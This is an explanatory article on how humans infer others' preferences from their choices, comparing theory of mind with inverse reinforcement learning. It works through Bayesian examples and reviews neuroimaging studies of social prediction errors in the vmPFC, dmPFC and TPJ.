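# How the brain infers what other people value, and how this compares with inverse reinforcement learning

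## What does it mean to infer someone's values from their choices?

People learn a lot about what others want by watching what they choose. Someone who sees a colleague choose an apple over a pear will guess that she prefers apples, and will be more confident if she makes the same choice the next day. The guess helps the observer predict her next choice or pick something for her. Psychologists treat such guesses as part of theory of mind, the capacity to reason about other people's beliefs, desires and intentions. Computer scientists study a closely related task called inverse reinforcement learning (inverse RL), which is inferring the rewards that explain an agent's observed actions.

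The guess can be wrong, because the pears may have been unripe, the colleague may have been fetching the apple for somebody else, or she may have reached into the bowl without looking. Anyone who infers a preference from a choice therefore relies, knowingly or not, on some account of how preferences produce choices. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) call such an account a forward model, which predicts a person's choices from their preferences. An inverse model infers preferences from choices, and it needs a forward model to do so.

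### From values to choices

In this literature a value is a number, the reward that a person expects from an option. The word is thinner here than in ethics, where someone's values may include principles that they would defend in argument and sometimes fail to act on. Reinforcement learning (RL) explains how such numbers could arise. A learner picks an option, sees what comes of it and corrects the expectation. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge (2020), in *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, give the rule in this form:

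new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward received − old estimate)

In symbols, V(t+1) = V(t) + α × [r(t) − V(t)]. The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. Suppose a customer expects a café's coffee to be worth 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and has a learning rate of 0.2. An excellent cup, worth 1, produces an error of +0.5 and raises the estimate to 0.6. A terrible cup the next day, worth 0, produces an error of −0.6 and lowers the estimate to 0.48. The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1, and the higher it is, the faster the influence of older outcomes fades. The latest outcome makes up 90% of the estimate and the one before it 9% when α is 0.9, compared with 20% and 16% when α is 0.2.

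A second rule turns values into choices. The simplest candidate would have people always take the option with the higher value, but real people waver. Most models in this field therefore assume noisy rationality: better options win more often, but not always. The usual formula is the softmax, also known as Boltzmann choice. For an apple and a pear it reads

P(apple) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (V_apple − V_pear)))

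The parameter β sets how reliably the person follows their own values. At β = 0 they choose at random. With a value difference of 1, they take the fruit they value more about 62% of the time at β = 0.5, 88% at β = 2 and more than 99% at β = 5. Only the product of β and the value difference enters the formula, so strong preferences followed unreliably can produce the same choice probabilities as mild preferences followed reliably.

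People also sometimes deliberately choose an unfamiliar option over the one they value most, to learn about it. Morishita and Suzuki (2026), in *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, give the example of someone new to a city who has found one good restaurant and must decide whether to go back or try another. If the person tries another to find out what it is like, an observer would be wrong to take that visit as a sign that they like it.

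### From choices back to values

Bayes' rule inverts the forward model, so that an observer can infer preferences from choices. The observer starts with a degree of belief in each candidate preference (the prior), multiplies it by the probability that a person with that preference would have made the observed choice (the likelihood), and rescales the results to sum to one.

Suppose an observer considers only two possibilities, "prefers apples by 1" and "prefers pears by 1", gives them equal odds and assumes β = 2. The softmax puts the chance of choosing an apple at about 0.88 under "prefers apples" and about 0.12 under "prefers pears". When the colleague takes an apple, the observer multiplies each prior by the matching chance, which gives 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 and 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06. The belief that she prefers apples therefore rises from 50% to 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.06) = 88%. That 88% is the prior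 for the next day, and a second apple raises it to about 98%. Each apple multiplies the odds that she prefers apples by e², or about 7.4, and each pear divides them by the same amount, so a pear on the third day would bring the belief back to 88%.

Those percentages depend on assumptions that did not come from the colleague's choices. An observer who assumes β = 0.5, which means she chooses fairly erratically, would be only 73% confident that she prefers apples after seeing her pick two. The percentages also depend on which explanations the observer considers, because Bayes' rule divides belief only among those. If the observer adds a third possibility, that she likes both fruits equally, and gives all three the same prior, two apples leave "prefers apples" at about 75% and "likes both equally" at 24%.

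The same calculation extends to sequences of actions, which make up most behaviour. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, open with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. They model such an agent as solving a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a sequential decision problem by its possible states, the available actions, what each action does, and the reward or penalty that follows. In their maze version, every step carries a penalty until the agent reaches its goal. An agent that plans well therefore takes short paths, and a detour is evidence about where it is heading. A softmax with parameter β allows for imperfect planning. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal. The probability of a goal, given the actions and the surroundings, is proportional to the probability of those actions under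 that goal times the prior probability of the goal.

How the observer explains the running woman's movements depends on which kinds of goal the prior allows. If it allows only a single fixed destination, the U-turn must reflect a low β, meaning that she pursues her goal noisily. If it allows goals to change along the way, she may have changed her mind. If it allows a stop before the final destination, she may have posted a letter and hurried on. Baker and colleagues compared such models with the judgments of adults watching figures in mazes. They liken the problem to vision, where the brain must work out a scene from a flat image that many different scenes could have produced. In both cases, the observer needs prior knowledge to choose among the possible explanations.

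### Inverse reinforcement learning and theory of mind

Inverse RL as a computational method dates from *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which set out the problem and three algorithms for it. Russell had raised the idea two years earlier in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), partly as a way to model human and animal behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task using the same MDP. An ordinary RL agent learns how to behave from the rewards it receives, whereas an inverse RL learner must find the reward function that best explains a record of an agent's behaviour. In the classical version, the learner also knows exactly how actions change the world.

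Arora and Doshi argue for inferring rewards instead of copying behaviour because rewards transfer better to new situations. For example, a driver merging onto a motorway brakes and accelerates in a pattern that suits that ramp and that traffic. Someone who copies the pattern elsewhere may crash, but someone who has worked out how the driver trades speed against distance from other cars can plan a safe merge on a different road.

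Ng and Russell found that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour, even when the behaviour is assumed to be optimal. One of these assigns zero reward to everything, because any behaviour is optimal for an agent to whom nothing matters. As a rule of thumb, Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule rests on the modeller's judgment about which answer is sensible, and later work has proved that relaxing the assumption of optimal behaviour makes the ambiguity worse.

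Baker and colleagues brought the idea into psychology in 2009. They proposed that people understand actions by "inverse planning", also called inverse RL, in which they assume that others plan roughly rationally and work backwards from actions to goals. A later version by Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, jointly infers what an actor wants, believes and sees. Jara-Ettinger (2019), in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, then made the general claim that observers predict a person's behaviour by running an RL model forward with the beliefs and desires the person might have, and infer those beliefs and desires from behaviour by inverting the model.

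Jara-Ettinger acknowledges that the usual reward function, which attaches a number to each state of the world, misses some of the structure of human desires. Someone may want coffee only after eating, or like coffee with sugar but neither alone. He also argues that watching a person fetch coffee cannot reveal how many separate rewards and costs influenced the choice, since the company of friends, an approaching meeting and the price could all have contributed. He proposes addressing this with strong background knowledge about the kinds of rewards people tend to have.

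### Payoffs, preferences and goals

An observer can draw different conclusions from a single choice. Suppose a man in a casino walks past one slot machine and sits down at another. He may know that the second machine pays out more often, he may like its design, or he may want to wait for a friend near the bar. The observer can learn about the machine's payoffs only by assuming that the man wants money, and about his taste only by assuming that the payoffs do not explain his choice.

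When the payoffs are unknown, the observer uses other people's behavior to learn about them. Morishita and Suzuki give the example of Adélie penguins, which wait at the water's edge until one bird dives. If no predator appears, the rest follow. The waiting penguins learn nothing about the first bird's tastes, since every penguin wants to avoid being eaten. Many laboratory tasks have this form. A participant watches another player choose between two symbols and tries to learn which one pays more often. Both players want money. Sometimes the participant sees the other player's winnings and sometimes only the choices.

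When an observer can see a person's options but not how the person weighs them, the observer has to infer the person's preferences. In *An Agent Independent Axis for Executed and Modeled Choice* (Nicolle, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2012), people chose between a small sum of money soon and a larger sum later. Individuals differ in how steeply they discount delayed money, and each participant learned a partner's habits by trial and error from the partner's earlier answers. *The neural basis of shared preference learning* (Farmer, Hertz and Hamilton, 2019) used taste in art. Participants picked the artwork they preferred from each pair and saw the choices of one agent who usually agreed with them and another who usually did not.

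Goals change faster than preferences. Even if all the running woman's tastes are stable, an observer still needs to know where she is going now. She may have a new goal a minute later without any change in what she values.

Studies labelled "inverse RL" differ in which of these is unknown. Jara-Ettinger notes that researchers have interpreted the reward function variously as a goal, a desire and an intention tied to one context, and that observers in some models infer the location of rewards they cannot see. This difference matters for any claim that the brain infers other people's values. When everybody in an experiment wants money and the participant works out which symbol pays, the participant is using behaviour to infer a hidden fact about the symbols. Evidence that people infer someone's preferences has to come from tasks in which preferences vary from person to person.

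### Looking for these quantities in the brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygenation, which lag neural activity by a few seconds. Older studies compared average signals between two conditions, such as looking at faces and looking at houses. In model-based fMRI, researchers first fit a model to a participant's choices by finding the learning rate and β that make those choices most probable. They then run the fitted model through the experiment to get a value and a prediction error for every trial, and search for brain regions whose activity rises and falls with these quantities.

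The medial prefrontal cortex often responds more to oneself than to other people, and some researchers had concluded that it specialises in representing the self. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge found the same overall difference in a study of their own, but when they analysed the data trial by trial, they also found that the area tracked learning about the participant, a friend and a stranger alike. Researchers trust this method largely because of recordings from animals, in which bursts of activity in dopamine neurons of the midbrain encode a prediction error. In humans the corresponding signal appears most reliably in the ventral striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives dopamine and responds to prediction errors in both social and non-social tasks.

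Three regions of the cortex come up repeatedly in work on other people's choices. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower part of the prefrontal cortex on the brain's midline, behind the forehead and above the eyes. Its activity typically tracks the subjective value of options, often as the difference in value between the chosen and unchosen options. The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (dmPFC) lies above it on the midline. Nicolle and colleagues note that the front portion of the dmPFC rarely features in studies of value outside social settings and becomes active when people attribute intentions to others. They distinguish it from a portion farther back, whose activity tracks value with the opposite sign to the vmPFC's. The temporoparietal junction (TPJ) is above and behind the ear, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences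 of others* (2025) reviews imaging work that links the TPJ to simulating other people's intentions and choices and to learning about them.

A match between a brain region's activity and a model's numbers is still a correlation. Activity that tracks the difference in value between two options may also track how hard the choice was, because choices get harder as the difference shrinks. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge list difficulty, salience and arousal among the alternative explanations for such signals.

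### Simulation or theory

To infer preferences with Bayes' rule, an observer has to know how likely each choice would be under each preference. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about where people get that knowledge, mostly without mentioning Bayes.

On the simulation account, observers use their own decision process to model the other person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who wants to predict her opponent's move. She imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, decides what she would do in that position, and predicts that the opponent will do the same. She doesn't need general knowledge of how minds work because she can use her own mind. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal established the modern form of this view in separate 1986 papers, and the philosopher Alvin Goldman became its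 best-known defender.

The rival account, called the theory-theory, holds that people have a body of knowledge about minds. They know that people who want something tend to go where they believe it is. If Steve wants a banana and believes there are none left at home but some at the shop, an observer can use this knowledge to predict that he will go to the shop, without imagining being Steve. Some developmental psychologists defended this account against the simulationists, including Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman in a 1992 paper.

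Both accounts can make the same prediction, so they are hard to tell apart from behaviour. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that they really differ in mechanism. Someone who pictures a yellow banana by using their own visual system is simulating another person's sight of one, whereas a super-reasoner who produced the same picture from detailed knowledge of how vision works would not be. This is one reason brain imaging entered the debate. If observers reuse their own machinery, the brain regions involved in their own choices should also be active when they predict someone else's. Shared regions would not prove that observers do this, since one region can take part in more than one process.

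Inverse planning is compatible with either side, and Baker and colleagues borrow from both. They describe the observer's knowledge as an intuitive theory of rational agents, but they also propose that people can interpret others' actions by running their own planning machinery in reverse. In practice observers may mix the two. Jara-Ettinger describes someone who arrives at a coffee shop to meet a friend and finds nobody there. At first he thinks she might have lost track of time, because he knows she is scattered. Then he remembers that the shop has a second branch next to her office, and concludes that she probably forgot about the two branches just as he had.

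## How do people learn to predict another person's choices?

The simulation account has a precise form in neuroscience called the direct-recruitment hypothesis. In *Learning to Simulate Others’ Decisions*, Suzuki, Harasawa and colleagues (2012) distinguished a strong version, in which the observer reuses both their own decision process and the brain circuits that carry it out, from a weak version, in which the observer reuses only the process.

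An experiment can test the strong version. If people predict someone else's choices with the same process they use to learn from their own winnings, then seeing what the other person chooses, and not just what that person wins, should not improve their predictions.

### One task for oneself and one for someone else

Suzuki and colleagues scanned 39 people and analysed 36, excluding three whose choices were outliers. In the control task, subjects chose repeatedly between two abstract patterns. On each trial exactly one pattern gave a reward, and subjects had to learn which one did so 75% of the time. The screen also showed how many points each pattern would give. These amounts changed at random, so the less likely pattern was sometimes the better choice because its reward was larger.

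In the other task, subjects watched someone else do the control task and guessed which pattern that person would pick. After each guess, they saw the person's choice and the pattern that had paid out. A correct guess earned a fixed reward, regardless of how much the other person won. The experimenters told subjects that they were watching a previous participant, but the choices came from a reinforcement learning algorithm.

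The algorithm was risk-neutral, so it valued each pattern at its reward probability times its reward size. Given a 75% chance of 30 points and a 25% chance of 100 points, it would lean towards the second, which has an expected value of 25 points against 22.5 for the first. A risk-averse person might well prefer the likelier 30. Because most people's attitude to risk differs from the algorithm's fixed one, the experimenters could tell whether subjects were predicting the other's choices or reporting what they would have done themselves.

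### The two errors

The model that Suzuki and colleagues propose starts with p, the subject's estimate of how likely the other person thinks pattern A is to pay out. The other person's values follow from it:

other's value of A = p × reward size of A

other's value of B = (1 − p) × reward size of B

An S-shaped function like the softmax turns the difference between these values into q, the probability that the other person will choose A. The subject's value for guessing A is q times the fixed reward for a correct guess. The same kind of function then turns the subject's values into a guess. The model therefore allows for noise in both the other person's choices and the subject's guesses.

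Once the subject has seen the result, p changes in response to two errors, each with its own learning rate:

new p = old p + (rate for sRPE × sRPE) + (rate for sAPE × sAPE)

The simulated-other's reward prediction error (sRPE) is the other person's outcome minus p, the outcome the observer thinks that person expected. The outcome is 1 if A paid out and 0 if it did not, so the sRPE is 1 − p or −p. The simulated-other's action prediction error (sAPE) is the other person's choice minus the probability the observer gave to that choice. If the other person chose A, to which the observer gave probability q, the sAPE is initially 1 − q.

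The sAPE needs converting before it can be added to p, because q is the probability of a choice and p is the probability of a payout. Suzuki and colleagues divide the sAPE by a factor K, a step they call a variational transformation. K is most naturally read as a slope, which measures how much the predicted chance of choosing A changes when p changes slightly.

In an invented example trial, p is 0.6 and the reward would be 55 points for A or 45 for B. The other person's values are then 0.6 × 55 = 33 for A and 0.4 × 45 = 18 for B. With β = 0.057, the softmax gives about a 70% chance that they choose A. If they choose A and it is rewarded, the sRPE is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the action error is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

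To convert the action error, consider what a slightly higher p would have predicted. Raising p from 0.60 to 0.61 raises the predicted chance of choosing A by about 0.012, so K is about 1.2. If that slope held throughout, p would have to rise by 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25 to make the choice of A certain. The value-level sAPE is therefore 0.25. With learning rates of 0.2 for the sRPE and 0.1 for the sAPE, the update is

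0.6 + (0.2 × 0.4) + (0.1 × 0.25) = 0.6 + 0.08 + 0.025 = 0.705

The two errors can also have opposite signs. If the other person had chosen A and A had not paid out, the sRPE would have been −0.6 and the new estimate would have been 0.6 − 0.12 + 0.025 = 0.505. The missed payout lowers p, and the person's choice of A raises it a little.

The algorithm's choices gave subjects evidence about whether their simulation of it was accurate. Subjects could see the payouts the algorithm learned from, but they didn't know its learning rate or starting estimate. If they had known both, they could have reproduced its beliefs exactly without seeing its choices.

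### What subjects did

When choosing for themselves, most subjects avoided risk. They picked the likelier pattern on more than 75% of trials, more often than a risk-neutral chooser would, and a risk-averse model best fitted the choices of 23 of the 36. When predicting the other's choices, they picked the likelier pattern significantly less often, at about the same rate as the algorithm. Only three subjects' predictions looked risk-averse.

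Suzuki and colleagues considered two ways subjects might have produced this result without simulating anyone. Subjects could have ignored the other person and treated the frame around that person's choice as the right answer, learning which pattern was "correct". A model of this strategy fitted their guesses much worse than any model that included simulation. Alternatively, subjects might have treated the other person's winnings as their own, but with less caution than they showed over their real winnings. They would then look risk-neutral whoever they were watching.

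To test the second possibility, the researchers ran a separate experiment outside the scanner, with 22 people in the final analysis, and added a risk-averse algorithm. Subjects' predictions shifted toward its choices, and a statistical test found no significant remaining difference, though a small one could go undetected in a group of 22. Subjects' predictions for the two algorithms clearly differed from each other.

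That experiment also comes closest in this work to showing that people learn someone's preferences, because subjects evidently picked up the other person's attitude to risk. That is a real preference, while p is only a belief about which pattern pays. The model doesn't explain how subjects picked it up, because it gives the other person's risk attitude a single value for all trials. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that subjects may have learned it during the trials, and leave the question to later research.

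The researchers then used Akaike's information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, to compare models that learned from the sRPE alone, from the sAPE alone, and from both. The model with both errors scored best and predicted 93% of subjects' guesses. A model with one error could predict many of the same guesses, so the comparison is stronger evidence for two errors than the 93%. A simpler check also supported two errors, showing that they were mostly uncorrelated and that each had its own effect on subjects' later guesses.

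### Where the signals appeared

Only vmPFC activity rose with the sRPE. A region that responded only to the other person's winnings could show a similar correlation, so the researchers examined the two parts of the error separately. Activity in the vmPFC rose when the other person's pattern paid out and fell when the subject had expected the payout, as a prediction error should.

The same part of the vmPFC also tracked subjects' own reward prediction errors in the control task. In both tasks, it tracked how likely subjects thought their chosen option was to earn them a reward at the moment they chose. When the researchers defined a region using any one of these four signals, they found the other three inside it. When they blurred the data less, the control-task signal at the moment of choice missed the threshold for significance, and they recovered the overlap only by loosening that threshold.

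Activity tracked the sAPE in other areas, namely the right dmPFC, the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe) and the TPJ on both sides. The dmPFC site was towards the back of that region, and Suzuki and colleagues suggest that sites further forward deal with more abstract facts about people. They cite a 2008 study by Behrens and colleagues, which found a site slightly further forward where activity tracked how far an adviser's honesty departed from what people expected.

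If these signals drive learning, people with stronger signals should learn more from the corresponding errors, and there was some evidence that they do. The correlation between signal strength and fitted learning rate was 0.36 for the sRPE in the vmPFC, and for the sAPE it was 0.33 in the dmPFC and 0.29 in the dlPFC. These correlations are modest, and by the researchers' measure the signals accounted for 12%, 14% and 23% of the variation between people. With 36 subjects, a measured correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.6. The tests were also one-tailed, meaning they tested only for a positive relationship. A two-tailed test would have left the dlPFC correlation just short of significance. Removing outliers raised all three correlations, to between 0.38 and 0.55.

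### Simulation, but not by direct recruitment alone

Suzuki and colleagues conclude that people simulate others, because the vmPFC was involved both when subjects learned for themselves and when they learned about someone else. They reject the strong version of direct recruitment because subjects also learned from the other person's choices, using an error signal (the simulated action prediction error, or sAPE) that appeared outside the vmPFC. The weak version is still consistent with the results, since an observer must simulate what the other person will choose before computing an sAPE. The researchers therefore describe the action error as an accessory to a core process of simulated valuation.

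In RIKEN's press release *How humans predict other's decisions* (2012), Suzuki suggested that the reward signal might be enough for predicting people with values like one's own, and that the action signal might become important for predicting people who are quite different. This is plausible, but the scanning experiment could not show it, because every subject in it predicted the choices of the same risk-neutral algorithm.

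The shared vmPFC region may give only limited support to simulation. Joiner, Piva and colleagues (2017), in *Social learning through prediction error in the brain*, note that if people understand others by a theory, the brain should process information about them like any other information about the world. But the vmPFC deals with value in general, so both accounts could lead to activity there.

A prediction error in the vmPFC is not in itself a sign of simulation, because it also occurs when there is nobody to simulate. *Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared prediction errors when the rewards went to the participant, to another person or to no one, and found that the vmPFC and ventral striatum tracked the errors in all three cases. The stronger evidence from Suzuki and colleagues is that the error was relative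 to what the *other person* expected, and that it remained when they controlled for the subject's own expectations and errors. Another approach is to bias people's own decisions and see whether their predictions of others shift too, as Stuchlý, Bavard and Gluth (2026) did in *Deciding to simulate*.

### Learning from others for one's own benefit

Two years before the RIKEN experiment, *Neural mechanisms of observational learning* (Burke, Tobler and colleagues, 2010) reported a similar pair of errors in a task with a different purpose. Its 21 participants also chose between two patterns, one of which gave a good outcome 80% of the time. Before choosing, each participant saw another player face the same pair. Participants had met this supposed player in the waiting area, but a computer made the player's choices. Depending on the condition, participants saw only the player's choices, the choices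 and their outcomes, or neither.

The more participants could see of the other player's choices and outcomes, the more often they chose the better pattern. They copied the other player on 66% of trials when they could see only choices, and on 41% when they could also see outcomes. They evidently copied more to make up for not seeing the outcomes.

Burke and colleagues modelled learning from another player's outcomes with an observational outcome prediction error, which is the other player's payoff minus the value the participant currently gave to the pattern that player chose. For learning from choices alone, they used an observational action prediction error, which is 1 minus the probability that the participant would have chosen the same pattern. At the start of a session that probability is 0.5, so the error is also 0.5. If the imitation rate is 0.2, the probability then rises to 0.6.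 The participant then chooses, sees the result and updates the values as usual.

These errors resemble the sRPE and sAPE, but they start from the observer's own expectations. Suppose a cautious observer would choose a safe pattern 85% of the time and thinks a bolder friend would choose it 60% of the time. When the friend picks it, the action error is 0.15 on Burke and colleagues' definition and, before conversion, 0.40 on Suzuki and colleagues'. The smaller error suits an observer deciding what to choose next, and the larger one suits an observer trying to predict the friend. Participants in the 2010 experiment could do well without representing the other player's expectations, because both players wanted the same thing from the same patterns.

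Suzuki and colleagues tested this difference in their own data by fitting a variant of their model in which the action error, as in the 2010 work, influenced the subject's next choice without changing what the subject had learned about the other person. This variant fitted worse than the original model. That makes sense for a task in which subjects had to predict, and it does not count against Burke and colleagues' model of their own task.

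The brain results were broadly similar. In the 2010 experiment, dlPFC activity followed the action error and vmPFC activity followed the outcome error. The evidence for the vmPFC was thin, however. The effect reached significance in a search confined to a small volume, and the supplementary tables from Burke and colleagues list nothing further for that condition at their usual whole-brain threshold. Suzuki and colleagues' finding in the same region, with a larger group and whole-brain correction, made the result considerably more credible.

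### What later work has confirmed

By 2026, reviewers Morishita and Suzuki were describing the division between the two errors as well established, with people learning from others' rewards through the vmPFC and from others' actions through the lateral prefrontal cortex. Suzuki also led the 2012 experiment, so their assessment is not independent. They cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Morelli, Sacchet and Zaki, which found that the vmPFC encodes reward prediction errors whether the reward goes to oneself or to someone else.

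Across many studies, the two kinds of error are less clearly separated by brain region. Joiner and colleagues collected studies that reported signals for errors in predicting other people's rewards in the vmPFC, but also in the dmPFC, the TPJ and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, which lies near the dmPFC on the midline. The regions they list for errors in predicting other people's actions include the dlPFC, the dmPFC and the striatum. So dmPFC activity, which tracked only the action error in the 2012 experiment, has tracked reward errors in other tasks.

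Findings are least consistent for the striatum. A person's own reward prediction errors are easiest to find there, so under a pure form of direct recruitment the other person's errors should appear there too. Suzuki and colleagues found only subjects' own errors in the ventral striatum, and only in the control task. Burke and colleagues found more activity when the other player did worse than predicted, the reverse of the expected pattern. Morishita and Suzuki note that some other studies linked observed errors to the striatum, but that the 2015 meta-analysis did not. The animal recordings that Joiner and colleagues review are also mixed. Dopamine release in the ventral striatum of rats rose when they saw another rat receive a reward, though less than for a reward of their own. In monkeys, neurons in the striatum responded to another monkey's actions but not to its rewards.

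In *Learning under social versus nonsocial uncertainty*, Martinez‐Saito and Gorina (2022) pooled imaging studies of social and nonsocial learning and found that most error-related activity was common to the two. They found some evidence of purely social error signals in limited parts of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe, and in the insula, a fold of cortex beneath it. Neither region is central to the 2012 account. On this evidence, people learn about others mostly with general-purpose brain mechanisms, which fits both the weak version of direct recruitment and a theory-theorist's view.

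Two studies suggest that these regions play a causal role. *Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Learning from Observed Outcomes* (2015) reports the impairment named in its title in patients with focal brain lesions. In *Causal involvement of dorsomedial prefrontal cortex in learning the predictability of observable actions*, Kang, Moisa and colleagues (2024) used magnetic stimulation to alter activity in the rear part of the dmPFC. People normally imitate more when someone's actions are predictable, and the experiment showed that this adjustment depends on the dmPFC. Neither study asked people to predict the choices of someone whose preferences differed from their own, so they support these regions' role in learning by observation more directly than their role in simulation.

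Imagined events can also produce prediction errors. In *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues (2025) asked 49 people to choose repeatedly between acquaintances and then imagine a scene with the one they chose, such as receiving birthday wishes or getting back a broken bicycle. Participants came to prefer the acquaintances with whom they had imagined unexpectedly pleasant scenes, and activity in the ventral striatum tracked these prediction errors. This is a different kind of simulation, since the participants learned how much they themselves liked somebody. Still, it suggests why the striatum might respond in some social tasks and not in others. Suzuki and colleagues had speculated that it responds to another person's outcomes only when those outcomes matter personally to the observer.

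People also have to use their predictions of others to make their own decisions. Ma, Harasawa and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Decision-Making with Predictions of Others’ Likely and Unlikely Choices*, analyzing data from 48 people. The screen displayed every payout probability in coded form, so participants had nothing to learn about the options during the task. Their own prizes depended on which option another person would pick, and they had to choose before finding out. They mostly compared their options by assuming the other person would make the likelier choice, but sometimes also considered the less likely one.

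Activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, towards the back of the brain's midline, tracked the comparison based on the likelier choice, while activity in the right dlPFC tracked the one based on the unlikely choice. In the 2012 experiment, activity in the right dlPFC had tracked the sAPE, which is largest when someone makes a choice the observer thought unlikely. Both quantities concern choices the observer did not expect, but in the later experiment the participant had to consider such a choice before the other person made it.

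## Can people infer hidden rewards from actions alone?

After every choice in the RIKEN experiment, the screen showed which pattern had paid out. Outside the laboratory, an observer often sees only the choice. A diner may notice that the man at the next table always orders the fish, but she may never learn how it tastes. If they like the same food, she can copy him. If she knows that he loves salty food and she hates it, his habit is a reason for her to order something else.

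Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017) tested whether people can infer hidden rewards from actions alone, in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*. They contrast two strategies. In imitation, the observer repeats the other person's actions without inferring the reasons for them. In inverse RL, as they use the term, the observer infers from those actions what rewards each option gives, then chooses based on the observer's own tastes.

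### Slot machines with hidden prizes

The researchers recruited 50 people and analysed data from 43, excluding the rest because of head movement or technical problems. Before the scan, each participant chose between pairs of foods, and the researchers used these choices to rank ten foods. From this ranking they built two artificial agents, one with tastes very similar to the participant's and one with very different tastes. Participants believed the agents were two men, Franky and Andrew, whom they were watching by live video.

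In the scanner, participants first learned an agent's tastes by watching it choose between pairs of foods. Every participant could then rank the foods as the agent did. Next they watched the agent play three slot machines. Each machine gave out the same three foods, the agent's most, middle and least preferred, but with its own fixed probabilities.

Two of the machines appeared on each trial. The agent chose on 100 trials and the participant on 50. Participants knew that the agent saw its prizes, but they never saw a prize, even after their own choices. At the end, the researchers drew one of each participant's choices at random and gave them a food from that machine to eat, so participants had a reason to work out which machine suited their own tastes.

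The agent had to learn about the machines too. It started with no preference among them, chose using a softmax rule, and updated its values with a prediction error after each prize. Its early choices were therefore little better than guesses.

Participants did well with both agents. Collette and colleagues compared how often participants chose their own best, middle and worst machines with how often the agent chose its own. The rank correlation was 0.7 for the similar agent and 0.6 for the dissimilar one. This difference was significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.04) but would not have been on a two-tailed test (p ≈ 0.08). The journal's reviewers worried that the researchers had switched to the one-tailed test after a two-tailed test failed to show a significant difference. The researchers replied that they had expected the dissimilar agent to be harder to learn from.

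Participants chose their best machine about equally often whether they had watched the similar or the dissimilar agent. After watching the dissimilar agent, they chose their worst machine more often and their middle machine less often. Someone who simply copied that agent would have favoured their own worst machine, so participants must at least have taken the difference in tastes into account.

### Working backwards from choices to prizes

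The full Bayesian model begins with the agent's beliefs. For each machine, the agent in effect keeps a count of how often each food has come out, which is what a Dirichlet distribution does. The agent then values a machine by weighting its liking for each food by the food's estimated probability:

value = (probability of food 1 × liking for food 1) + the same for foods 2 and 3

The agent's choice between the two machines follows a softmax on the difference in their values. The observer knows what the agent likes but not which prizes came out, so must consider every prize that could have come out and how well each would explain what the agent did next.

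Suppose the agent values three foods at 3, 2 and 1, and starts with a count of one for every food at every machine. Machines A and B are then both worth 2. The agent picks A, and the prize is hidden from the observer. If it was the favourite food, the counts for A become 2, 1 and 1, and A is now worth 2.25. If it was the middle food, A is still worth 2, and if it was the least liked food, A is worth 1.75. With β = 4, the chance that the agent picks A over B again is 73% after the favourite food, 50% after the middle one and 27% after the least liked one. If the agent picks A again, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the hidden prize was the favourite food rises from 33% to 49%, and the probability that it was the least liked food falls from 33% to 18%. If the agent switches to B instead, the probabilities are 18% for the favourite food and 49% for the least liked one.

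This calculation assumes that the agent and the observer start with the same beliefs about the machines and that the observer knows this. It is difficult mainly because the number of possible prize sequences triples with each choice, reaching about 5 × 10⁴⁷ after 100 choices. The observer has to weight every sequence by how likely it was and how well it fits the agent's choices, and allow for every possible set of food probabilities. Collette and colleagues considered this intractable and fitted a simpler rule to their participants' choices.

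### The approximation

The simpler rule, called approximate inverse RL, treats a choice as a sign that the chosen machine gives out food the agent likes. After each choice, the observer multiplies the estimated probability of each food at the chosen machine by a constant between 0 and 1. For the choice to count in that machine's favour, the constant must be largest for the agent's favourite food. The observer applies the same three constants in reverse order to the rejected machine and leaves the probabilities for the third machine, which was not on the screen, unchanged. The observer must then rescale each machine's products to sum to one, a step missing from the published equations.

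With multipliers of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and starting beliefs of 1/3 for each food, the products are 0.20, 0.17 and 0.13. They sum to 0.5, so the new beliefs are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. An agent whose likings are 3, 2 and 1 would value the machine at

(0.40 × 3) + (0.33 × 2) + (0.27 × 1) = 2.13

A participant with the opposite tastes (1, 2 and 3) would value it at

(0.40 × 1) + (0.33 × 2) + (0.27 × 3) = 1.87

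Both values began at 2, so one choice by the agent has made the chosen machine look better for the agent and worse for the participant. The values are reversed for the machine that the agent turned down, so this participant should now prefer that one.

The rule is much cruder than the full model. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the observer's beliefs about a machine depend only on how often the agent chose it and how often the agent turned it down. An agent that picks A ten times and then B ten times leaves the observer with the same beliefs as one that alternates between them. Under the full model, the switch would suggest that A had started to disappoint. The rule also treats the agent's first choice as evidence, although the agent knew nothing about the machines at that point.

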